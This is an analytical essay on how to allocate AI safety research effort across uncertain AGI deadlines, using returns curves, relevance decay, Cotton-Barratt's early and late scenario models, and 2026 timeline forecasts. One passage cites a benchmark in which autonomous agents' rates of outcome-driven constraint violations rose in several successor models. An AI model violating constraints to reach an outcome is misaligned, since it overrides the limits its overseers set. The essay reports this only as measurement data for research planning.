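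(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^(−*β*) × *I*^*λ*.

Here *A* is the level of technology, *I* is the yearly research input and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *β* describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and *λ* describes how well labor adds up when people work at the same time. If *λ* is 1 and cumulative research is large, integrating the equation shows that *A* rises as a power of cumulative research, so the logarithm of *A* rises with the logarithm of cumulative research. The same history therefore fits a logarithmic curve if progress is measured in percentage terms, and a power curve if it is measured by the level of *A*. Nobody knows which measure corresponds to a lower chance of catastrophe. The data are good evidence that returns diminish, but much weaker evidence that they diminish logarithmically.

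If a field has a clear measure of output, a planner can fit the curve to its past results. In Cotton-Barratt's example, medical research grows by 3 percent a year and adds six months of healthy life per decade. Each 3 percent increase then adds 0.6 months, which implies that a doubling would add about 14 months. AI safety has no comparable record of results.

It is also a young field, and the rule seems to fit young fields less well. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total workforce in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. Logarithmic returns fitted the mature disciplines, but a square-root law seemed to fit their early phases better. Under a square-root law, a tenfold increase in cumulative research cuts the marginal value by a factor of about 3.2, compared with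 10 under a logarithm. Someone using the logarithmic rule would then overestimate the advantage of working where few others will. The number of first-rate contributors is a questionable measure of progress, though, and Wagner-Döbler found that returns fluctuated a good deal.

### Where the curve bends the other way

The logarithmic formula also fails outside the range from *x* to *y*, giving a negative chance of success below *x* and a chance greater than one above *y*. Cotton-Barratt thought that returns may be higher than the formula predicts at the very start of a field and lower near its end.

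Knowledge about the problem's difficulty can further change the shape of the curve. Suppose that any solution to the problem in the illustration would also need 5,000 researcher-years of routine testing. The first 6,000 researcher-years would then have no chance of success, and the logarithmic curve would begin only after them. Vaccinating the world against COVID had a similar minimum cost. Increasing spending from \$1 million to \$2 million would have achieved almost nothing directly, while increasing it from \$100 billion to \$200 billion could have made a large difference.

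A slow but reliable method has the opposite effect. If researchers know a method that will certainly work after 100,000 researcher-years, the chance of success rises logarithmically to 67 percent and then jumps to 100 percent when they reach that total. The labor that completes the total is worth far more than the labor just before it.

Returns may also increase at first if several results are useless without each other. The derivation for a field of many problems adds up the benefits of each solution, but if one unsolved problem is enough to cause a catastrophe, solving four out of five may achieve very little. Suppose that safety requires solving five problems, each with the difficulty range from the earlier illustration, and that researchers always divide their time equally among them. If the difficulties are independent, the marginal value of research keeps rising until the total reaches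 about 273,000 researcher-years, when the chance of solving all five is still under 7 percent.

The result is an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. A simple version is

*P*(*z*) = *z*³ / (*z*³ + *m*³),

where *m* is the total that gives an even chance of success. The table compares it with the logarithmic illustration, setting *m* at 10,000 researcher-years. The gains are in percentage points for 100 more researcher-years.

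| Total by the deadline | Chance, logarithmic | Gain, logarithmic | Chance, S-shaped | Gain, S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10% | 0.72 | 0.8% | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 33% | 0.14 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 50,000 | 57% | 0.03 | 99% | 0.005 |

Suppose the field will have done 2,000 researcher-years of work by an early deadline, or 10,000 by a later one. With the logarithmic curve, extra work is worth five times as much if the deadline is early. With the S-shaped curve, it is worth about six times as much if the deadline is late, because the early case is almost hopeless. If the two deadlines are equally likely, it is therefore better to prepare for the early one under the logarithmic curve and the late one under the S-shaped curve. Cook and Corlouer fit an S-shaped curve in their full model.

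Some evidence supports the rising part of the curve, but it comes from research groups, not whole fields. *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) uses a survey of German groups in three scientific fields and reports increasing returns over some ranges of size. Some groups would have gained from growing. Such gains may disappear at the level of a field if the size of its groups can be adjusted.

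To use an S-shaped curve, a planner also needs some idea of where the steep part lies. If the planner thinks *m* could be anywhere between 1,000 and 1,000,000, averaging over the possible curves again gives something close to the logarithmic curve. The advice to favor later deadlines depends on having a reason to expect the steep part near the total the field will reach by those deadlines.

### How much problems differ in tractability

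Effective altruists often compare problems by their tractability, which is the share of a problem that doubling its resources would be expected to solve. Some argue that tractability varies much less than people think. If the baseline is 10 percent per doubling, a single doubling would fully solve a problem ten times more tractable, which is rare. A problem ten times less tractable than the baseline would need about a thousand times its present resources to have even a 10 percent chance of being solved. They argue that most solvable problems seem easier than that, so tractability usually varies by no more than a factor of a hundred.

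Critics answer that this argument largely assumes its conclusion. A problem can have no plan of attack, as with teleportation, or no solution at all. Neglect may be a bad sign if people have stayed away because nobody could use the money. A high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem, has tried everything she knows and can get no help may well have less than a 1 percent chance of solving it in the next 100.

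The formula for a single problem explains much of this disagreement. In that model, tractability before work starts is ln 2 / ln(*y*/*x*), so it depends only on how wide the range of plausible difficulties is. It is 10 percent if the range covers a factor of a thousand and 5 percent if it covers a factor of a million. It would fall to 0.1 percent only if the range covered about 300 factors of ten. Not knowing how difficult a problem is therefore can't by itself make the problem a hundred times less tractable than the baseline. That would take specific evidence, such as a good reason to think the problem is impossible or the solution lies far beyond any total the field could reach. The student has such evidence, unlike someone new to the problem.

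Multiplying average importance by average tractability can also mislead. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a box contains an easy puzzle that pays \$1 or a hard one that pays \$1,000 but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being solved. The average prize is about \$500 and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about a half, which suggests an expected reward of about \$250. The true expected reward is about \$1. The same mistake is possible with AI safety if extra research helps mainly in cases where the risk was already small.

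### Limits on working in parallel

The curves so far treat a thousand researcher-years as the same amount of research whether a hundred people work for ten years or a thousand people work for one. This ignores serial depth, Ord's point that some steps have to wait for others. A simple way to include it is to let yearly progress be *L*^*λ*, where *L* is the number of people doing research and *λ* is below 1, as in Jones's equation. If *λ* is 0.5, a hundred people working for ten years produce 100 units of progress, while a thousand people working for one year produce about 32. The returns curve should then use the total of these units instead of researcher-years.

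The value of *λ* is uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 and cites some evidence that it is above 0.5. It also cites work by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that about half of the apparent penalty on parallel work arises because the most able people tend to enter research first, so average ability falls as a field grows. A planner who already counts later recruits as less productive than the field's founders should therefore use a higher *λ*, to avoid counting the same loss twice.

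The estimates are weak. Erdil and colleagues mention a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research input. But they warn that researchers often can't find any measure of input that explains progress better than *λ* = 0, which would mean that input had no effect.

*Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) shows how an exponent of 0.5 could arise. In its model, each researcher has a level of knowledge and at random moments either advances it by one step or copies somebody who knows more. In the best case, everyone can see who is ahead, and researchers at the front try to advance while the others catch up. The speed of a field with *N* researchers is then about √(2*N*/π), so doubling the speed takes four times as many people. Larger fields move faster, which leaves each person with more catching up to do. About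 8 percent of all actions are advances in a field of 100 researchers, and fewer than 1 percent are in a field of 10,000.

In the worst case, researchers know nothing about who is ahead and copy colleagues at random. Each added person then speeds up progress by less, and the speed never exceeds a fixed limit. If researchers spend half their time on new work, the limit is about 1.36 steps in the average time between one person's actions. Nunn and colleagues model knowledge as a single sequence of steps, so their results apply best to a field in which each finding builds on the last. A field with many separate problems could do better by spreading its people among them.

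Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, sets a stricter limit. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) states it for a job in which a share *p* of the work can proceed in parallel. With *N* workers, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*),

which never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*). Suppose that a research program needs 1,000 researcher-years and that 1 percent of the work must happen in sequence. A hundred people would take about 20 years, a thousand would take 11, and no number of people could finish within ten. If the deadline is nine years away, further recruiting can't save that program. Even the parallel part may go more slowly than the formula predicts, because people have to coordinate. Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering, holds that the cost of communication grows with roughly the square of the number of people.

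Working in parallel can still be worth the waste when time is short. *AgentRxiv* (2025) compared one automated research system with three running in parallel, each writing 40 papers. The three reached performance milestones sooner, but they duplicated some of each other's work and cost about \$280 in total, compared with \$92 for the single system.

Serial depth also changes the advice to recruit first, even when everybody knows the deadline. In the earlier example with one researcher, ten years and a yield of 0.3, recruiting until 3.3 years remained produced the most researcher-years. With *λ* at 0.5, that plan gives 9.1 units of progress, while doing research throughout gives 10. If the community switches all at once, the best time is when 1/(*λg*) years remain, here 6.7, which gives 11 units. A gradual shift gives about 12.4. It starts with about 7 percent of labor in research and has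 everyone doing research for the last 3.3 years. With *λ* at 0.75, the best single switch comes 4.4 years before the deadline and gives 15.5 units, so recruiting first is worth much more if the penalty on parallel work is mild.

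## How much early work loses by being early

On the returns curves, a researcher-year today counts as much as one just before the deadline, provided both still help when the deadline comes. Early work often no longer helps by then, because of what Ord called nearsightedness. The relevance weight, *n*(*t*, *T*) for work at date *t* and deadline *T*, measures this loss. A weight of 0.2 means five researcher-years today help as much as one at the deadline.

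The total that belongs in the returns curve is then

*R*(*T*) = ∫ *n*(*t*, *T*) × *q*(*t*) d*t*,

where *q*(*t*) is the yearly amount of direct research and the integral covers all the years up to *T*. With logarithmic returns, one more researcher-year at date *t* raises the chance of success by

*n*(*t*, *T*) / (*R*(*T*) × ln(*y*/*x*)).

The weight affects this formula twice, because it applies to everyone else's work as well as to the added work. If a field does 100,000 researcher-years of work and only a tenth of it still helps, one more researcher-year adds 0.1 to a total of 10,000, which is the same proportion as adding 1 to 100,000. So a loss that falls equally on all work lowers the chance of success but doesn't change the marginal value. Early work is worth less than later work only to the extent that it loses more.

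### Four ways to lose value

Researchers who start early may work on the wrong problem, or on the right problem with an approach that doesn't suit the systems that eventually arrive. Later tools may speed up the work, so that a result that takes a year now would take three months. A correct finding may also go out of date, or people may forget it.

A planner can estimate a factor for each of these losses and multiply them, as long as each factor covers only the work that survived the earlier losses. For illustration, factors of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 give a weight of 0.09, which is close to Ord's guess of less than a tenth even though none of the four losses is extreme. Ord's guess also accounts for early work that others would have done anyway. If that is half of early work, a tenth overall corresponds to a relevance weight of 0.2.

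How much to discount early work for better tools depends on the unit of labor. If tools will make researchers four times as productive, the planner can either count a researcher-year today as a quarter of a later one or count a later one as four of today's. Doing both makes early work look sixteen times less productive instead of four. Likewise, if the model already converts research by AI systems into present-day researcher-years, also discounting early work for those systems' productivity would count that productivity twice.

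### One factor or steady decay

Cotton-Barratt compares work for a world where AI arrives within 20 years with work for a world where it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. He gives each scenario one weight for how much of its value the work keeps, and only the ratio of the two weights matters. Five researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated this ratio for him at 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. At the median of 1.5, work on the early scenario keeps 1.5 times as much of its value as work on the late one. The researcher who answered 0.5 expected it to keep only half as much. Work on the late scenario can keep more of its value because people preparing for distant AI can choose more general questions.

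Cook and Corlouer instead treat research as a stock that loses a constant fraction of itself each year. If *μ* is the decay rate, then

d*R*/d*t* = *q* − *μR*,

and the relevance weight is

*n*(*t*, *T*) = exp(−*μ*(*T* − *t*)).

This form gives a separate weight for every possible deadline. At 3 percent decay, present work has a weight of 0.55 if the deadline is 20 years away and 0.12 if it is 70 years away. Cotton-Barratt's late scenario uses a single factor for that whole range.

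If the deadline is equally likely in every year of each scenario, Cotton-Barratt's median ratio of 1.5 corresponds to steady decay of only 1.2 percent a year, and the highest estimate, 3, to about 3.4 percent. Decay of 12 percent a year, which is also within the range that Cook and Corlouer considered, would give a ratio of about 25. Part of the gap arises because steady decay applies to the same piece of work at both deadlines, while Cotton-Barratt allowed for different work in each scenario. Even so, the five researchers seem to have expected research to keep its value much longer than the faster decay rates imply.

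Decay has little effect on when a community with a known deadline should stop recruiting, because the plan already leaves research until near the end. The switch to research moves from 1/*g* years before the deadline to ln(1 + *μ*/*g*)/*μ* years, where *g* is the yield from recruiting and *μ* is the decay rate. In the ten-year illustration with a yield of 0.3, that is 2.8 years at 12 percent decay, compared with 3.3 without decay. Decay has a larger effect on how much is lost by starting research early. With decay, recruiting first produces about three and a half times as much relevant research as doing research throughout, up from two and a half times without it.

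### The estimate for language models

Cook and Corlouer based their decay rate on a question about the large language models of 2022. If AGI doesn't come until 2050, what fraction of the research on those models will still be useful? They guessed between 1 and 30 percent. The decay rate is

*μ* = −ln(fraction still useful) / years.

Over the 38 years they used, 1 percent implies decay of about 12 percent a year and 30 percent implies about 3 percent. Their post gives both rates as −0.12, where the minus sign marks a loss, but the second should be −0.03. The 38 also looks like a mistake, because 2050 was 28 years away when they wrote. Over 28 years, the rates are about 16 and 4 percent, so the useful part of the research halves every 4 or 16 years.

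The paper's model assumes that research becomes 3 percent less useful each year, with a 90 percent range from 1 to 20 percent. At 3 percent, 43 percent of research from 2022 would still be useful in 2050, which is more than the paper's highest guess for work on language models. The 3 percent rate makes sense only if much safety research is on other subjects and stays useful longer.

That was more plausible in 2022 than it is now. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), agent foundations, the most theoretical branch of the field, fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025 as researchers moved to language models. Paper counts are only a rough measure of effort, and theoretical work can go out of date too. But a planner who accepts Cook and Corlouer's guesses about language models should probably use a rate above 3 percent for today's field.

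### When the paradigm changes

Steady decay poorly describes a change that makes earlier work useless all at once. *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety* compares studying present systems to working on transport safety in the horse-and-buggy era. Cars removed the problem of horse waste in the streets but brought air pollution. The equivalent in AI would be deep learning or reinforcement learning becoming obsolete.

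If such changes come at random, at a rate of *κ* a year, and each leaves a fraction *f* of earlier work useful, the average weight is

exp(−*κ*(1 − *f*)(*T* − *t*)).

Occasional changes that destroy earlier work have the same form as steady decay. A 3 percent annual rate could describe a change about once a decade that destroys 30 percent of earlier work, or a change about once in 33 years that destroys all of it. The average loss is the same, but an extra researcher-year has a different value in each case because research has diminishing returns.

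For example, suppose a field does 10,000 researcher-years of work early and 2,000 just before the deadline, with the logarithmic curve from the previous section. In one case, exactly half of the early work still helps. In the other, either all of it helps or none does, with equal probability. The average weight of early work is 0.5 in both cases.

If half the early work is sure to be lost, the total is 7,000 and the chance of success is 28 percent. An extra early researcher-year is then worth half as much as an extra late one. With the gamble, the total is either 12,000 or 2,000 and the average chance of success is 23 percent. An extra early researcher-year is then worth only a seventh as much as a late one, because it survives only when plenty of other early work does too.

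The gamble also makes it valuable to prepare for a paradigm change. An early researcher-year that helped only if the paradigm changed would be worth six times as much as one that helped only if it did not. Preparing for the change would still be the better choice at any probability of change above one in seven. This assumes that people can do fully useful work on a technology that doesn't exist yet. If only a fifth of that work were relevant, the probability would have to exceed about 45 percent.

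Researchers disagree about how likely such a change is. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects superintelligence to come from what he calls brain-like AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that probably more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Many of them would agree that the algorithms might change, he writes, but they answer every other question as though the algorithms won't. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he describes the coming change as much bigger than the one from recurrent neural networks, an older design for processing text, to transformers. If he is right, the neglected work is the most likely to remain useful after the change.

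*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, answers that paradigms are new to different degrees. It arranges the history of AI as a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 to the transformer in 2017 and chatbots in 2022. Future AGI will share some ancestor with present models, and will very likely still use neural networks and probably deep learning.

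The tree suggests that a planner can estimate the loss for each piece of work by asking which technique it depends on and how likely future systems are to use that technique. A method that works on any deep network would still work if the transformer were replaced, but one that relies on the transformer's internal structure might not. Since *f* depends on the work as well as on the change, a single figure for the whole field will be too low for some projects and too high for others.

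### Weights for different kinds of work

Findings about a particular model probably lose their value fastest. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares models from nine product families with their successors on the same 40 scenarios. Misconduct rates fell in five families and rose in four. The rate rose by 23 percentage points for Grok and 15 for GPT, so anyone relying on the old figures would have badly misjudged the new models. The other seven changes could be sampling noise, so a new version doesn't always make an old measurement useless.

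The scenarios themselves were still useful for testing the successors. Tests also become less useful over time, but some last for years. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar et al., 2026) found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to tell the models apart well. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 42.9 percent of these benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those over five.

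Steady decay would not produce these figures. If 43 percent of benchmarks wore out within two years at a constant rate, at least 75 percent would have worn out after five. The difference between the age groups isn't statistically significant, and widely used benchmarks may be the ones that lasted. Still, the pattern fits a mix in which some tests wear out almost at once and others hardly at all. A planner who fitted one decay rate to such a mix would underestimate how much survives to a distant deadline.

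It is therefore better to give each kind of work its own weight. The table does this for a deadline ten years away. Its numbers are illustrative and come from no source.

| Kind of work | Right problem | Right approach | Later labor saved | Still valid | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General method | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Finding about one model | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
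| Trained researcher | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Over ten years, the first weight is equivalent to steady decay of 14 percent a year and the second to 46 percent. Cook and Corlouer used a similarly high rate, 50 percent, in an alternative model for work with an immediate benefit, such as building safety ideas into current systems. At that rate, 61 percent of the benefit remains after one year and 37 percent after two.

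Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, suggests that rankings of current models age quickly, while findings about how people and institutions use AI often last longer. This proposed classification doesn't include decay rates, but it is a reason to give governance research a separate weight.

The trained researcher's weight, unlike the other two, depends on how long she would need to retrain for another problem. The 0.9 assumes that retraining after a change of paradigm takes one of her ten years. With a deadline 20 years away, that year would be a twentieth of her working time, so her weight would rise to 0.95, while the weight of a finding would fall. Her later research still needs a separate relevance weight for each year she does it.

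### Counting each loss once

Many estimates of decay already include several of the four losses. Cook and Corlouer asked how much research would still be useful, and research on the wrong approach would not be, so a planner who multiplies their 3 percent by a separate factor for the wrong approach counts that loss twice. The recruiting equation already includes, as attrition, the chance that a trained person leaves the field, so the table gives that person a 1 for staying valid.

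Overlap between the relevance weight and the discount rate is harder to notice. Cotton-Barratt's discount rate includes the chance that unforeseen events ruin long preparations. Cook and Corlouer's 2 percent rate covers unknown risks and catastrophes that would make safety work useless. A planner could easily count a change of paradigm in both the discount rate and the relevance weight. With 3 percent decay and a 2 percent discount rate, work done today for a deadline in 28 years keeps about 25 percent of its value. Counting the 3 percent again in the discount rate reduces that to about 11 percent.

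Counting a loss in the wrong part of the model can also reverse the advice. A higher discount rate favors work aimed at early deadlines, because success at distant ones counts for less. Faster decay in the relevance weight favors waiting to do the research, because old research counts for less. A loss belongs in the relevance weight if work done after the event would still matter, as it would after a change of paradigm, and in the discount rate if it would not, as after a catastrophe that ends civilization. If the event is that somebody else solves the problem first, the loss belongs in the allowance for other people's work.

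## Planning for an uncertain deadline

If everybody knew the deadline, a planner could value a year of research from a returns curve and a relevance weight. Since nobody does, the planner has to work out the value for each possible deadline and weight it by that deadline's probability. With logarithmic returns, one more researcher-year at date *t* is worth

*V*(*t*) = Σ *p*(*T*) × *n*(*t*, *T*) / *R*(*T*),

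where the sum covers every possible deadline *T* after *t*. Here *p*(*T*) is the probability of that deadline, *n*(*t*, *T*) is the relevance weight, and *R*(*T*) is all the relevant research that the community will have done by then. The formula leaves out the constant from the logarithmic curve, which is the same for every deadline. A planner who discounts later success can multiply each term by the discount factor for that date.

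Two effects in the formula favor early work. First, work done in 2032 is wasted if the deadline came in 2030, so starting later removes terms from the sum. Second, early deadlines get more weight than their probability alone would give them, because the community will have done less research by then and additional research is more valuable when the total is small.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of an early deadline, with 5,000 researcher-years done by then, and a 70 percent chance of a late one, with 100,000 done by then. If the relevance weights are equal, the early term is 0.3/5,000, or 0.00006, and the late term is 0.7/100,000, or 0.000007. The early deadline therefore accounts for about 90 percent of the marginal value, and would still account for more than half if its probability were only 5 percent.

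A planner who averaged the two totals first would get 71,500 researcher-years and underestimate the value of extra work almost fivefold. The result also depends heavily on the returns curve. With the earlier S-shaped curve and a 50 percent chance of success at 50,000 researcher-years, the late deadline would account for 92 percent of the marginal value.

### What waiting costs

The hazard rate is the chance per year that the deadline arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. If the rate stays at 10 percent a year, the chance that the deadline has not arrived by year five is exp(−0.5), or about 61 percent. A researcher deciding whether to do a year of safety research now or in five years should therefore wait only if the work would be more than 1.65 times as relevant by then, other things equal.

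Other things are rarely equal, because the rest of the field keeps working. If its cumulative research grows by 20 percent a year, the field will have done more research in total by any deadline that is still possible after five years, so extra work adds less. Relevance would then have to rise by a factor of about 4.5.

If the deadline is known and research loses relevance at 12 percent a year, waiting five years makes new research about 1.8 times as relevant, because it has less time to go out of date. Waiting does not have this effect if the deadline is uncertain and the hazard rate is constant. At a hazard rate of 10 percent a year, the expected time to the deadline is ten years today. If the deadline has not arrived five years from now, the expected time will still be ten years, so new research will have just as long to go out of date. Waiting then helps only if people learn something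 in the meantime about the systems that are coming, or if the hazard rate has gone up.

An uncertain deadline also removes most of the advantage of recruiting first. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 people, a yield of 0.3 and a deadline known to be ten years away, recruiting first gave a 46 percent chance of success and doing research throughout gave 33 percent. If the deadline instead has a constant hazard rate of 10 percent a year, it is still ten years away on average, but it has a 49 percent chance of arriving in the first 6.7 years, before the recruiters have done any research. Overall, recruiting first then gives a 28 percent chance of success and doing research throughout gives 26 percent. Recruiting for four years and then switching to research gives 29 percent.

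### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report is the main application of this reasoning to AI. In his early scenario, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and in his late one it takes 20 to 70. He left out longer timelines because present work would probably matter less in them. The work useful in each scenario may differ a good deal. People preparing for early AI might have to assume a particular design and solve the problem for that design, while those preparing for late AI could encourage others to enter the field.

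His first model concerns the direct value of work. It compares one term of the general formula with another:

value of S work / value of L work = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S).

Here *p* is the probability of each scenario, *n* is the relevance of present work and *r* is the total relevant research done by the deadline. Cotton-Barratt omitted a constant for how widely the possible difficulties range. Even if the difficulties spanned six orders of magnitude for one problem and three for the other, that constant would change the answer only by a factor of two.

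The second model concerns growth. It assumes that research on each problem grows exponentially until the deadline, and that this growth comes from the work already done. Suppose people have done *h* researcher-years on a problem and the total will grow by a factor *G*. One extra researcher-year now raises the final total from *hG* to (*h* + 1)*G*. With logarithmic returns, the gain is proportional to ln((*h* + 1)/*h*), which is about 1/*h* whatever *G* is. The length of the wait therefore drops out, and only the probabilities and the work done so far matter:

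value of S work / value of L work = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S).

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the four ratios from a small group of researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. They discussed only the first ratio before giving their estimates.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, S to L | 8 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, S to L | 5 | 1.5 |
| Total research by the deadline, L to S | 5 | 10 |
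| Research done so far, L to S | 5 | 3 |

With these medians, the direct model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario is about three times as valuable as extra work on the late one. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra work on the late scenario is about one and a half times as valuable as extra work on the early one.

Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions. In the direct model, work today has no effect on how much work others do later, which leaves out the main advantage of a distant deadline. In the growth model, growth never levels off and none of it comes from outside, which exaggerates the same advantage. He expected the truth to lie somewhere in between. He tentatively favored more work on early AI, and concluded more firmly that work on neither scenario is hundreds of times more valuable than work on the other. An unusually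 good opportunity in one scenario will therefore often be better than an ordinary opportunity in the other.

The estimates give only weak support for any stronger conclusion. They all came from one institute, and Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one person's answers with another's could reverse the result. He also tried to check the conclusion without a model, by asking whether people would naturally neglect the possibility of AI arriving early. Many people prefer to work on close, concrete problems, which suggests they would not neglect it. But someone who correctly gives early AI a 1 percent chance will usually see it fail to arrive, and will then feel that the chance was always zero. Few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look foolish afterward. He thought this reluctance was probably stronger than the preference for close problems.

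According to a footnote in the report, planners should not average the ratio of the value of early work to the value of late work. Suppose a planner thinks it equally likely that early work is worth 10 and late work 1, or that early work is worth 1 and late work 10. Early and late work are then equally valuable on average. But the average ratio of early to late is (10 + 0.1)/2, or about 5, which seems to favor early work, and the average ratio of late to early is also about 5. The planner should average each value separately and then divide.

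The resource totals need the same care, because the model uses 1/*r*. If the late total is equally likely to be 10,000 or 1,000,000 researcher-years, its average is 505,000, but the average of 1/*r* corresponds to a total of about 20,000. Using the average total would make late work look about 25 times less valuable than it is.

### Newer probabilities need new resource estimates

The median probability ratio of 0.22 means that, if AI arrives within the 70 years, there is an 18 percent chance that it arrives in the first 20. Few forecasters would now put the chance that low. If AI is equally likely to arrive in either period, the ratio is 1, and the direct model gives 15 while the growth model gives 3. If AI is three times as likely to arrive in the early period, the models give 45 and 9. Both models would favor early work in either case.

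These results combine a new probability with a resource ratio from 2015, and the two are not independent. Evidence that AI may come soon also draws people and money into safety research, which raises the total for the early scenario and lowers the value of adding to it. The AI safety workforce has grown quickly since 2022, and this growth may raise the late total even more if it continues for decades. Research by AI systems could increase either total. The old median of 10 may therefore be too high or too low, so a planner has to estimate it again for periods that start today. At a ratio of 3, for example, the direct model would give 4.5 and 13.5 instead of 15 and 45.

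Dividing the future at 20 years is also less useful than it was, because much of the current disagreement is about dates within the first 20 years, including whether the deadline is one year away or ten.

### Forecasts in 2026

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

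The group's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions within a year. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. The forecast for 2027 followed less than three months later.

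The main reason for the last change was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. They take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4 percent even under their fastest model.

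METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A planner should therefore hesitate to replace a whole distribution with the newest forecast, even if that forecast deserves a good deal of weight.

Other forecasters expect a much later deadline. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article comparing several predictions, reports that a panel at the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median forecast of 2050 for AGI. Ord gives his own distribution in *Broad Timelines*, and a post on the blog Multiplier reports the views of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

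| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Greenblatt | Not given | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
| Ord | March | AI that could take over if misaligned and doubles the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
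| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May | AI that outperforms top human experts at non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | Median 2050 |

The forecasts differ partly because they are for different milestones. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without a definition that would let anyone judge the prediction later. The news site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October survey of 103 AI researchers in which 22 percent said that AGI already exists, 24 percent expected it within two years, and 4 percent thought it impossible. If AGI were the deadline, the 22 percent would have to conclude that safety research is already too late, which presumably few of them believe. A planner needs the date after which research stops helping, and a forecast of some other milestone is only a guide to that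 date.

The post on Multiplier replaces the single deadline with a spread of important decisions, some before a milestone and some after. Greenblatt puts 15 percent of the importance before 2029, 25 percent in 2029–2032, 20 percent in 2033–2036 and 40 percent later. This distribution is noticeably later than his forecast for when AI research will be automated. These shares would replace *p*(*T*) in the general formula.

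Forecasters' track records give some reason to take the earlier dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly. But 18 months is a short test, and a forecaster who underestimates the next year's progress can still be right about how long the final steps will take.

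The disagreement matters to a planner mainly because it changes how much the relevance of research must rise to justify waiting. Ord's distribution gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI in the next five years, so relevance must rise by a factor of 1.25 to justify waiting that long. On Greenblatt's forecast, the factor is about 2. A planner who takes the November forecast as the deadline would need a factor of between 1.5 and 2.9 just to wait until 2028.

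Because the general formula is a weighted sum, a planner who trusts several forecasters can average their probabilities for each date. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of a deadline before 2028, with a median of 2027, and another gives a 5 percent chance, with a median of 2050. Weighting them equally gives a 27.5 percent chance of a deadline before 2028. This is close to the 30 percent in the first example, where the early deadline had most of the marginal value. Averaging the medians instead would give a date around 2038 and leave out the chance of an early deadline.

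### Acting on a broad distribution

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should stop trying to decide whether timelines are short or long. Well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them have wide ranges themselves. Kokotajlo, for example, is known for short timelines, but in the distribution Ord discusses, from before the November update, his median was 2030 and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

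The hazard rate in Ord's distribution also changes over time, so a constant rate is only a starting point. His figures imply a rate of about 3.5 percent a year for the first three years, 6 to 7 percent from then until 2038, and an average of less than 2 percent for most of a century after that. While the rate is rising, waiting brings a researcher closer to the most likely deadlines. If 2038 passes without transformative AI, the expected wait will get longer, and slow projects will become more attractive than they are now.

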